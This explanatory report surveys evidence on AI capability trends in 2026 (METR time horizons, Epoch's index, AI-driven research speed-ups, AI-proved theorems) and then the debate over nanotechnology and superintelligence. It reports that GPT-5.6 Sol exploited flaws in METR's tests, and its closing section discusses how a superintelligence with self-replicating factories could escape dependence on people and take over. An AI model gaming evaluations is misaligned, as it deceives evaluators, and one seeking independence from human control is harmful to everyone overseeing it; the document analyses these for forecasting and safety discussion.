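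Forecasts based on the older rate soon looked too low. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, to allow for some acceleration. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Mythos Preview reached about 17 by April.

### Where the time horizon breaks down

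The newest values are the least certain. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) introduced the current version of the test, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. If a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, its true ability could be slightly or far beyond them, so the range for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 61 hours. METR's David Rein, as quoted by Understanding AI, insisted that people should take the warning about "extremely noisy" measurements literally. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to 12 after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting.

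Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in the tests. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human timings. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that changes with task length would distort the growth rate. For example,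 if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

Some of the past growth in AI ability might look more impressive than it was because of how task difficulty varies with length. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range during 2024, so a steady rise in ability would have looked like a spurt.

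That can't explain the growth since early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, already past the easy stretch. A year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, is more than six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, whereas the seven-month trend predicts a gain of about 3.3 times over a year.

METR has since tried to raise the ceiling on what its tests can measure by using far longer and more open-ended tasks, in a November update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that takes judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered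 none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Epoch AI's index

An index that combines many tests should be less sensitive to the flaws of any one of them. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Such an index estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch uses a standard formula from educational testing:

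chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a question has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1, the first model has a 27% chance of answering it correctly and the second has a 73% chance. On an easier question with the same a and a difficulty of 120, the chances are 73% and 95%. The gap between the models is 20 points on either question, so researchers can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. But what counts as an equal step depends on the formula, as it does with chess ratings.

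Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the mathematical index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. A jump followed by faster progress was also common in AI Impacts' history of technology.

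Several changes happened at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Epoch also found that several continuously accelerating curves fitted the data almost as well as the two straight lines, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. But developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work, and the three measures that did speed up lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Because they share that bias,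 their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks.

### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

Progress on any index comes in steps because companies release models one at a time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Capabilities Index for longer than any other model. To count as a real jump, a new model has to beat the trend across releases, not just the previous model.

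Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is the most discussed candidate for a sudden jump. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put it about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Epoch's July newsletter reported that public disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked after the model appeared, a sign that AI was finding them at scale. But disclosures also rise when more people search, so the spike doesn't measure how much better the model was.

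A gain of seven months is tiny compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' history, where most of the major examples equaled centuries of progress. It is still substantial, because seven months of progress at the current rate would roughly triple the time horizon METR measures.

The jump also looks smaller on measures broader than hacking. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outside estimates placed Mythos Preview about on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company had made about six months of progress in two. So the model was a leap in hacking but perhaps an ordinary advance overall.

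### Emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden gains in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In three-digit addition, for example, success stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models.

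Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, and neither gave credit for a near miss. When the researchers rescored arithmetic by how close each answer came, the same models improved smoothly.

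The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Each generation of a model below makes half as many mistakes per step as the last, and a single mistake ruins the answer:

| Generation | Accuracy per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% | 27 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% | 55 |
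| 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% | 111 |
| 6 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% | 221 |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see almost nothing for two generations and then a rapid rise. The last column, which works like METR's time horizon, doubles with each generation. METR's measure looks smooth partly because it tracks how long a task the AI can manage, rather than whether it can manage one particular task.

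Better scoring doesn't smooth out every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. People also often need the whole answer to be right. A bank can't use a payment program that is 97.5% correct at each of 100 steps, so the third and fifth generations would differ far more in value than in accuracy.

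### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematical proof is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, and in autumn 2026 AI systems began to settle major open problems. Besides OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts OpenAI produced in a single batch. In October OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that an outside committee accepted the proof. In November AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics.

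One of these results shows that a small advance can overturn an important assumption. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, and many other results in the field depended on that assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplifying and strengthening a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, a change that alone would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers.

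Earlier results gave good reason to expect something like this. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI also found faster ways to multiply matrices that year. By April 2026, Epoch's mathematical index was rising at its faster rate.

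The scores couldn't be used to predict which theorems models would prove, or when. Test questions have answers that someone has already reached with existing methods, and a model that gets nearly all of them right could be barely able or fully able to do original research. A forecaster who followed the scores could reasonably have expected important proofs within a few years, but predicting so many within about two months would have been much harder.

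Some of the suddenness comes from how laboratories publish. If researchers hold back results for months and then release hundreds at once, the public record jumps even if the model improved a little every week. The AI systems also built on earlier human work. The Yang–Mills committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the work its proof relied on. Mathematicians can spend decades completing most of what the solution to a famous problem needs, and whoever adds the last piece then appears to have done it all.

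### Trials with programmers

If AI is helping to cause the acceleration, it should make the people who build AI more productive. But in METR's first controlled trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

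METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and got a less certain result. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. By then many programmers were unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they most wanted it, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. The way they worked had also changed. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) discusses the difficulty of timing people who run several agents in parallel. When a programmer starts one agent and does another job while it works, the time spent on the first task is hard to determine.

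The tools in both trials are well out of date, so a slowdown in early 2025 is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between how fast the programmers believed they worked and their measured speed is still relevant, because laboratories rely heavily on what their staff report.

### Tasks completed and research done

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing code that serves models to users.

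Doubling the share of tasks an AI agent completes falls well short of doubling research speed. Suppose each task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt always takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 2.81 hours per task, including the time spent doing failed tasks by hand. At 46%, the average is 2.12 hours. If such tasks make up half of the job and AI doesn't help with the other half, the researcher works about 3% faster at the 23% success rate and 17% faster at 46%.

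Real researchers also choose what to delegate. If they hand over only the jobs they expect an agent to manage, the success rate overstates how much of their work AI can do. If they start delegating harder jobs, the rate may stay flat while AI becomes much more useful. They may also delegate work they would otherwise have skipped. An analysis that an agent produces ten times as fast has little value if nobody would have paid for it before. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about gains in value separately from gains in speed.

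OpenAI's figures allow a comparison between actual research work and METR's cleaner tasks. If success falls with task length as it did for Mythos Preview, a rise from 23% to 46% on three-hour tasks means the 50% horizon grew from about 40 minutes to two and a half hours. These horizons are far below METR's estimates for frontier models, but they grew at a similar rate, with a doubling time of a little under four months.

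Naam (2026) is less impressed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that at 80% reliability, estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations implied. Both calculations can be right if agents are learning to finish more of the longer tasks some of the time without becoming reliable at them. The 80% figure matters more for work that nobody has time to check.

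### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, although some of his colleagues disagreed.

A simple version of the calculation gives code a weight of 40% in research output and holds the rest of a researcher's work constant. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code rises only fourfold and output rises by a factor of 1.7.

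Staff estimates have climbed even faster. Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, and by November employees were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

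A better test is to look at the models a company produces. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 doing this at Anthropic, with access to internal test results, staffing data and computing power figures. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with other causes more important in late 2025.

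The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with its rivals. The evidence about causes is also hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative.

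The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the public data points and thought they fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than METR's headline figure, though still considerable, and the pattern would repeat what Epoch found with reasoning models.

Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress may sound contradictory, but the two numbers describe different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps between them:

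1. Better software is only one source of progress, and training compute is the other. If the pace doubles while compute grows as before, software has to supply all of the increase, so it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. Researchers' work is only one source of better software, because they also need computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be roughly the square of the gain in software progress. Allowing for some doubt about the first step, Cotra puts it at four to nine times.
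3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the gain in labour has to go on growing, and she guesses that it now stands at about tenfold.

The result is similar with the yearly growth factors that Genewein and colleagues use, 3.75 for hardware and 3 for algorithms. If hardware kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall exponential rate, and the square of 3.2 is about 10.

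Cotra's tenfold figure is close to what the staff report, but the agreement doesn't confirm either number. Her calculation starts from a doubling, though the true gain might be 1.4 times, and it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. The calculation does explain how staff could feel that their laboratory had been completely transformed while its models improved only twice as fast.

Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

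Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed. He changes his view of whether an intelligence explosion would follow only moderately, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. He also notes that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning started to work well. If AI contributed less to the faster pace, such discoveries must have contributed more, and they might not continue.

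## Does superintelligence depend on nanotechnology, or nanotechnology on superintelligence?

Superintelligence probably doesn't depend on molecular nanotechnology. AI has reached its present level on chips made by printing patterns with light, and nobody has yet built a machine that assembles useful objects atom by atom. Nanotechnology is more likely to depend on superintelligence, or at least on AI that designs better than people do. If so, it can't be a shortcut to superintelligence, but it might still let a superintelligence use its intellectual lead to gain physical power suddenly.

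### Which would come first?

Drexler linked the two technologies in *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that popularised the word "nanotechnology". He expected automated design systems to make very complex molecular machines possible. According to *Nanotech and AI*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, these systems would not need human-level intelligence as long as they could handle far more complexity than a human designer.

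The essay's author thought this prediction had come true so early that people took it for granted. In the 1990s the author had written a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they had to carry out, and engineers were already starting to see this as ordinary design automation. But chip-design software works well because manufacturers have repeatedly measured how the building blocks it uses behave. Designers of molecular machines have hardly any tested parts to choose from, so even a very clever program would have less data to work with.

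In 1998, in the same exchange of comments in which More and Chislenko replied to Vinge, Bostrom considered it an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first. He thought either would lead to the other fairly soon. Mature nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a human brain. Researchers could then find the software, perhaps within a few years, using neural networks or genetic algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection. Or they could upload outstanding human brains and run them faster. A superintelligence, in turn, should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly.

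Nanotechnology could lead to superintelligence only if hardware was the main thing missing. Bostrom admitted that if the software turned out to be very hard and nobody could upload a brain, superintelligence would have to wait. Uploading seemed to require nanotechnology. Horgan wrote in his special report with Zorpette that even believers in uploading conceded that no existing device could do the job and expected nanobots to enter the brain and record its activity from inside.

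Bostrom did not think nanotechnology alone would bring a singularity. He expected progress to be very fast by the standards of the time, but people would still have to design all the complex machines and medical instruments, and several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things. Vinge agreed, and expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Bostrom thought a superintelligence without nanotechnology might still bring a singularity, although it could not turn the Earth into a giant computer within a few days.

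Economics gives another reason to think that design and organisation matter more than control over atoms. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) estimated that manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy and the physical equipment for it only about 5%. Nanotechnology by itself might make this equipment cheap, but even if the equipment became free, the saving would equal only about two years of ordinary growth in a rich country. A "genie" factory that could make anything from a design would also need to automate quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would take AI far more advanced than any that existed, in which case powerful AI would have to come before this more powerful form of nanotechnology.

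Few of these writers claimed to know how events would unfold. In 1998 Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", estimated that it would arrive around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. In 2000 he was still listing several routes to it.

### Forecasts of nanotechnology

Forecasts from people close to the field were much too optimistic. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who works on the theory of molecular machines, expected that by 2020 there would be assemblers (machines that could build almost anything from molecules). He and Robert Freitas were the leading figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project that began in the early 2000s. Its members hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. The Foresight Institute essay, written around 2009, put "real AI" about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that.

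Ben Snodin, a researcher with a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, later made a far more cautious forecast. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), he gave a median date of 2110 for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is possible at all. He also cited a guess that Hanson made in 2013.

| Forecaster | Expected arrival of advanced nanotechnology |
|---|---|
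| Drexler, 1995, as Yudkowsky reported it | About 2015 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2010 at the latest |
| Merkle | By 2020 |
| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2000s | By 2030 |
| Foresight Institute, about 2009 | About 2029 |
| Hanson, 2013 | In 100 to 300 years |
| Snodin, 2022 | 2110, if it is possible |

The first three dates have passed, and the two around 2030 look unachievable. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 but never completed the first, a working prototype of its basic assembly operation. The Foresight essay was too optimistic about both technologies but right about their order. In late 2026, people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, but nobody argues that nanofactories have.

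### More computing power without assemblers

Around the end of the 1990s, some scientists expected molecular electronics to bring the next great increase in computing power. MIT Technology Review's *Nano Hype* quotes Mark Reed, the head of electrical engineering at Yale, who expected a molecular computer to be "dirt cheap". Researchers had already demonstrated a single molecular switch, but nobody had shown how to connect billions of them with wires a dozen atoms thick.

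Chip factories don't have to place parts one by one because they use light to print billions of transistors at once and then add the wiring in layers. A large AI chip now contains more than 200 billion transistors. Its features are extremely small, but the factory doesn't control the position of each atom.

Most of the growth in AI's effective compute came from larger spending and better algorithms rather than better chips. At the rates DeepMind estimates, better hardware alone takes six years to produce the growth that all three together produce in one. Bostrom was right that neural networks would become very capable once researchers had enough hardware, but companies got that hardware mainly by buying more chips.

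Nanotechnology could still make a difference later. Snodin thought its first major effect would probably be cheaper and more powerful computers, and that these might bring forward the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If molecular manufacturing suddenly made chips a thousand times better, the gain would equal about three years of growth in effective compute. That would be a leap, but molecular manufacturing is much further from working than AI is.

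### Is advanced nanotechnology possible?

Nanotechnology already exists in one sense, since every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids in a precise order to make proteins. The dispute is whether engineers could build a much more general and productive system, and especially whether it could work the way Drexler proposed, with tiny rigid arms, gears and conveyor belts.

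Snodin separates several levels of ambition and gives rough odds that each is physically possible:

| Capability | Chance that it is possible |
|---|---|
| Precise molecular machines that assemble small molecules into something useful | Certain, since ribosomes do it |
| Complex systems of very stiff machines that work quickly in a vacuum | 50% |
| The same, producing a wide range of excellent goods quickly and cheaply | 5–25% |
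| Any nanotechnology with similar manufacturing power | 20–70% |

He defines "quickly" as a kilogram of machinery making a kilogram of products in three days or less, and "cheaply" as a kilogram costing no more than $1,000. He calls the numbers unstable personal guesses, but they are useful because they separate two claims that people often conflate. Ribosomes prove that molecular manufacturing can work, but they are weak evidence that diamond gears can.

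The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley was the best-known opponent of Drexler's version of nanotechnology. He argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky, because the tools needed to control every atom in a reaction would not fit into the space around it, and atoms would bond to the tools and not come off. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce many of the materials engineers want. Drexler's machines were supposed to work without water, but Smalley thought they would then lack the fine control that makes enzymes effective.

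Neither Drexler nor Smalley won the argument outright. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can put molecules together precisely, but they don't resolve Smalley's doubts about the particular machines Drexler had in mind. The argument also became bitterly personal, as the physicist Richard Jones describes in *New book on Nanoscale Science and Technology*. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones complains that many opponents thought the flaws in Drexler's ideas were too obvious to need serious argument, while supporters often told critics that everything was already worked out in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*.

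### Jones's objections

Jones made the more detailed case against the mechanical approach. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises three obstacles he named, all of which arise because matter behaves so differently at very small scales.

The first is viscosity. A swimmer who stops kicking glides on for a metre or two, but a ball 100 nanometres wide moving through water at 10 micrometres a second stops within a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom once nothing pushes it, because its momentum is tiny compared with the drag. Brownian motion, caused by constant collisions with surrounding molecules, also carries such a ball about 5 micrometres in a random direction in one second, or 50 times its own width. Surfaces also tend to stick together at this scale. Making an object a million times shorter in every direction gives it a million times more surface area relative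 to its volume, so forces between surfaces that hardly matter to a car engine can jam a molecular one.

Cells make use of these conditions. Their machines are soft, and they use random motion to bring molecules together and sticky surfaces to hold them there. In the Foresight Institute interview *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones accepts that biology proves advanced nanotechnology possible. But he thinks it doesn't support the idea of shrinking mechanical engineering, which he expects to be much harder than many of Drexler's followers believe. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, from the same IEEE Spectrum issue on the singularity, Jones (2008) therefore expected medical nanobots to be "more bio than bot".

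Supporters reasonably reply that Drexler's later designs would work in a vacuum, where there is no water to slow the machines or knock them about, and that very stiff parts would vibrate less. But a factory working in a vacuum would have to take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules that would react with its tools. Freitas and Merkle also disputed Jones's 2008 article on technical grounds, and he answered them in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*.

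In 2005, Jones proposed six pieces of work that would help settle the question. In the Foresight Institute interview, he said that new design software had brought some progress on three of them, but that this progress seemed to have stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on two others.

The US Congress also asked for an independent review. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which favoured early planning for the technology, put his case to the committee in February 2005 and published a revised version as *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005). The committee, part of the National Research Council, reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or energy-efficient a molecular manufacturing system could become. It did not declare the technology impossible, and it recommended funding experiments to connect the theory with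 real demonstrations.

### What laboratories have built

In 1989 IBM scientists used the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange xenon atoms into the company's initials. The experiment showed that people could move single atoms where they wanted, at least on a very cold metal surface. Progress since then has been slow. In 2023 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, said that nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Researchers mostly push, pull or slide atoms across a surface, and picking one up and putting it down reliably is much harder.

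Moriarty began as a critic of the Nanofactory Collaboration, then agreed to test its ideas and led its only experimental team. Nearly everyone else worked on theory. The theorists had concentrated on diamond and similar materials because these are so stiff, and had simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The first simulations showed the problem Smalley had called "sticky fingers", in which atoms stick to the tool instead of staying where it puts them. One version of the tool pulled the atoms away again in four attempts out of five, and another did so every time. In a later simulation, which the researchers considered more realistic, the better version succeeded on every attempt.

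An experiment could have shown which simulation was right, but the team never got that far. Moriarty's group started work on diamond in 2008, and after ten months it had only a few blurred images of the surface. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether a tool had left its atoms in the right place. The group changed to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and made a tiny switch operated by mechanical force. The wider collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

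Even a tool that worked well would be too slow to serve as a factory by itself. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and one tool placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble it. A useful factory would therefore need enormous numbers of tools working at once, which is why Drexler's supporters attach so much importance to machines that can copy themselves.

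Accuracy is another problem. A tool that succeeds 99.99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake, and practically no chance of completing a million. To have even odds of completing a million, it could fail only about once in 1.4 million attempts. Machines that detect and repair errors could be less accurate, but they would need sensors and repair tools. Yudkowsky, who admired *Nanosystems*, thought Drexler had been properly conservative except in assuming that a broken part would fail immediately, visibly and without damaging anything else.

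Chemists and biologists have done better with other approaches. *When will artificial molecular machines start working for us?* (2011) describes synthetic molecular switches as very common but designed molecular machines as rare. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to pioneers of such machines, including tiny lifts and muscles. Chemists have also raced "nanocars" at up to 300 nanometres an hour. At that speed, a nanocar would take nearly eight years to cross a finger. DNA has proved a particularly good material because researchers can design strands that fold themselves into chosen shapes. One team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones points out that these successes borrow from biology and look very different from Drexler's mechanical designs.

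AI has helped most with proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes they fold into, and David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington uses computers to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for both achievements. Protein design is probably the closest real technology to the automated design that Drexler imagined in 1986, but its products are still soft molecules, and most work in water. They may lead to excellent drugs and catalysts long before anyone uses them to build harder machines, if anyone ever does.

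Slow progress in nanotechnology is weaker evidence against it than it would be if the field were popular. Snodin estimated in 2022 that only $10 million to $100 million a year was spent on work aimed fairly directly at advanced nanotechnology, mostly at two companies that he thought had not chosen the most promising approach. In his experience, most researchers in relevant fields had never heard of the goal. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* reports that mainstream scientists paid little attention to Drexler's more radical claims. A large, well-funded programme might go much faster, but the early stages offer few products that would pay for it.

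### The odds with and without AI

Snodin guessed that people had come perhaps 10% of the way to molecular manufacturing in 35 years. At that pace, the rest would take another 315 years. He still put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 1 to 2% even if transformative AI did not come first, because a breakthrough or a determined private effort might unexpectedly speed up progress.

He calculated the chance that AI would come first and then develop nanotechnology by 2040 like this:

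chance of transformative AI × chance that nanotechnology is possible × chance that AI develops it in time

16% × 50% × 40% = about 3%

Together the two figures give his overall estimate of 4 to 5%. The 16% now looks much too low. If it were 80%, for illustration, the same calculation would give 16%. The last factor should probably rise too, because AI that became transformative in 2030 would have ten years to work on the problem, while AI that did so in 2039 would have one. Under almost any recent AI forecast, most of the chance of early nanotechnology therefore comes from AI developing it.

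*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* points out that a process capable of automating science would transform the world in its own right. By the time it produced nanofactories, the transition to superintelligence might already be well under way or over, so nanotechnology might come too late to be a shortcut.

### From a lead in thought to physical power

Nanotechnology could still make the effects of a takeoff more sudden. A superintelligence that existed only in a data centre would depend on people for electricity, chips and anything it wanted done in the physical world. If it had nanomachines that could build power supplies, computers and more nanomachines, it would need very little help from people.

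In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that most technologies leave their developers dependent on the rest of the economy. Someone who writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and can't improve either. A molecular factory that made its own parts from common atoms, and its own solar cells for power, would not need outside suppliers. Each improvement could then speed up the next without waiting for anyone else.

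The value of a head start in such a race depends on how quickly the factories copy themselves:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If factories double every three days, the slowest rate that meets Snodin's definition, a group with a week's lead has about five times as many factories as its rival. If they double every six hours, the group has about 270 million times as many, at least until it runs out of materials, energy or space.

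Yudkowsky did not think even this would automatically let the leader take over the world. The leader would also need weapons, surveillance or some other means of control, which someone would have to design. He expected design and debugging to remain hard even after manufacturing became easy, just as software takes large numbers of programmers even though they control every bit in the computer.

He also accepted that self-replication could develop gradually. A factory might make half of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, and buy the rest. The parts bought to build one conventional factory would be enough to complete two of these factories at the first stage, ten at the second and 100 at the third. Meanwhile, rivals would have similar machines as well as their existing weapons. The last 1% still matters a great deal, because only a factory that needs no bought parts can keep multiplying after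 its suppliers stop selling to it.

Hanson thought the scenario assumed too much self-sufficiency. In an online discussion of nanotechnology, he had already objected that cheap fabrication would not remove the costs of inventing, retooling for and selling products (Hanson 1996). In *Dreams of Autarky* he argued that people became rich through a worldwide division of labour, and that small isolated groups had always fallen behind large connected ones. He suspected that people imagine self-sufficient factories and colonies because human minds evolved in small, self-sufficient tribes.

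During the 2008 debate he applied this to what Yudkowsky called full-scale nanotechnology. The Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)* quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky's phrase makes people picture a fridge-sized home appliance that can make anything. He thought they were generalizing too much from the personal computer, when there was "no general law of increasingly local production". AI now supports his point, because the most powerful computing happens in a few enormous data centres that depend on suppliers worldwide.

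Yudkowsky answered that a small group might not need much manufacturing. He imagined a laboratory that emulated human minds on molecular computers, at 10,000 times normal speed, shortly before its competitors could do the same. It would need only about a cubic metre of these computers and a megawatt of electricity. A lead of 50 minutes would give its researchers almost a year of thinking time, in which they might find ways to run even faster.

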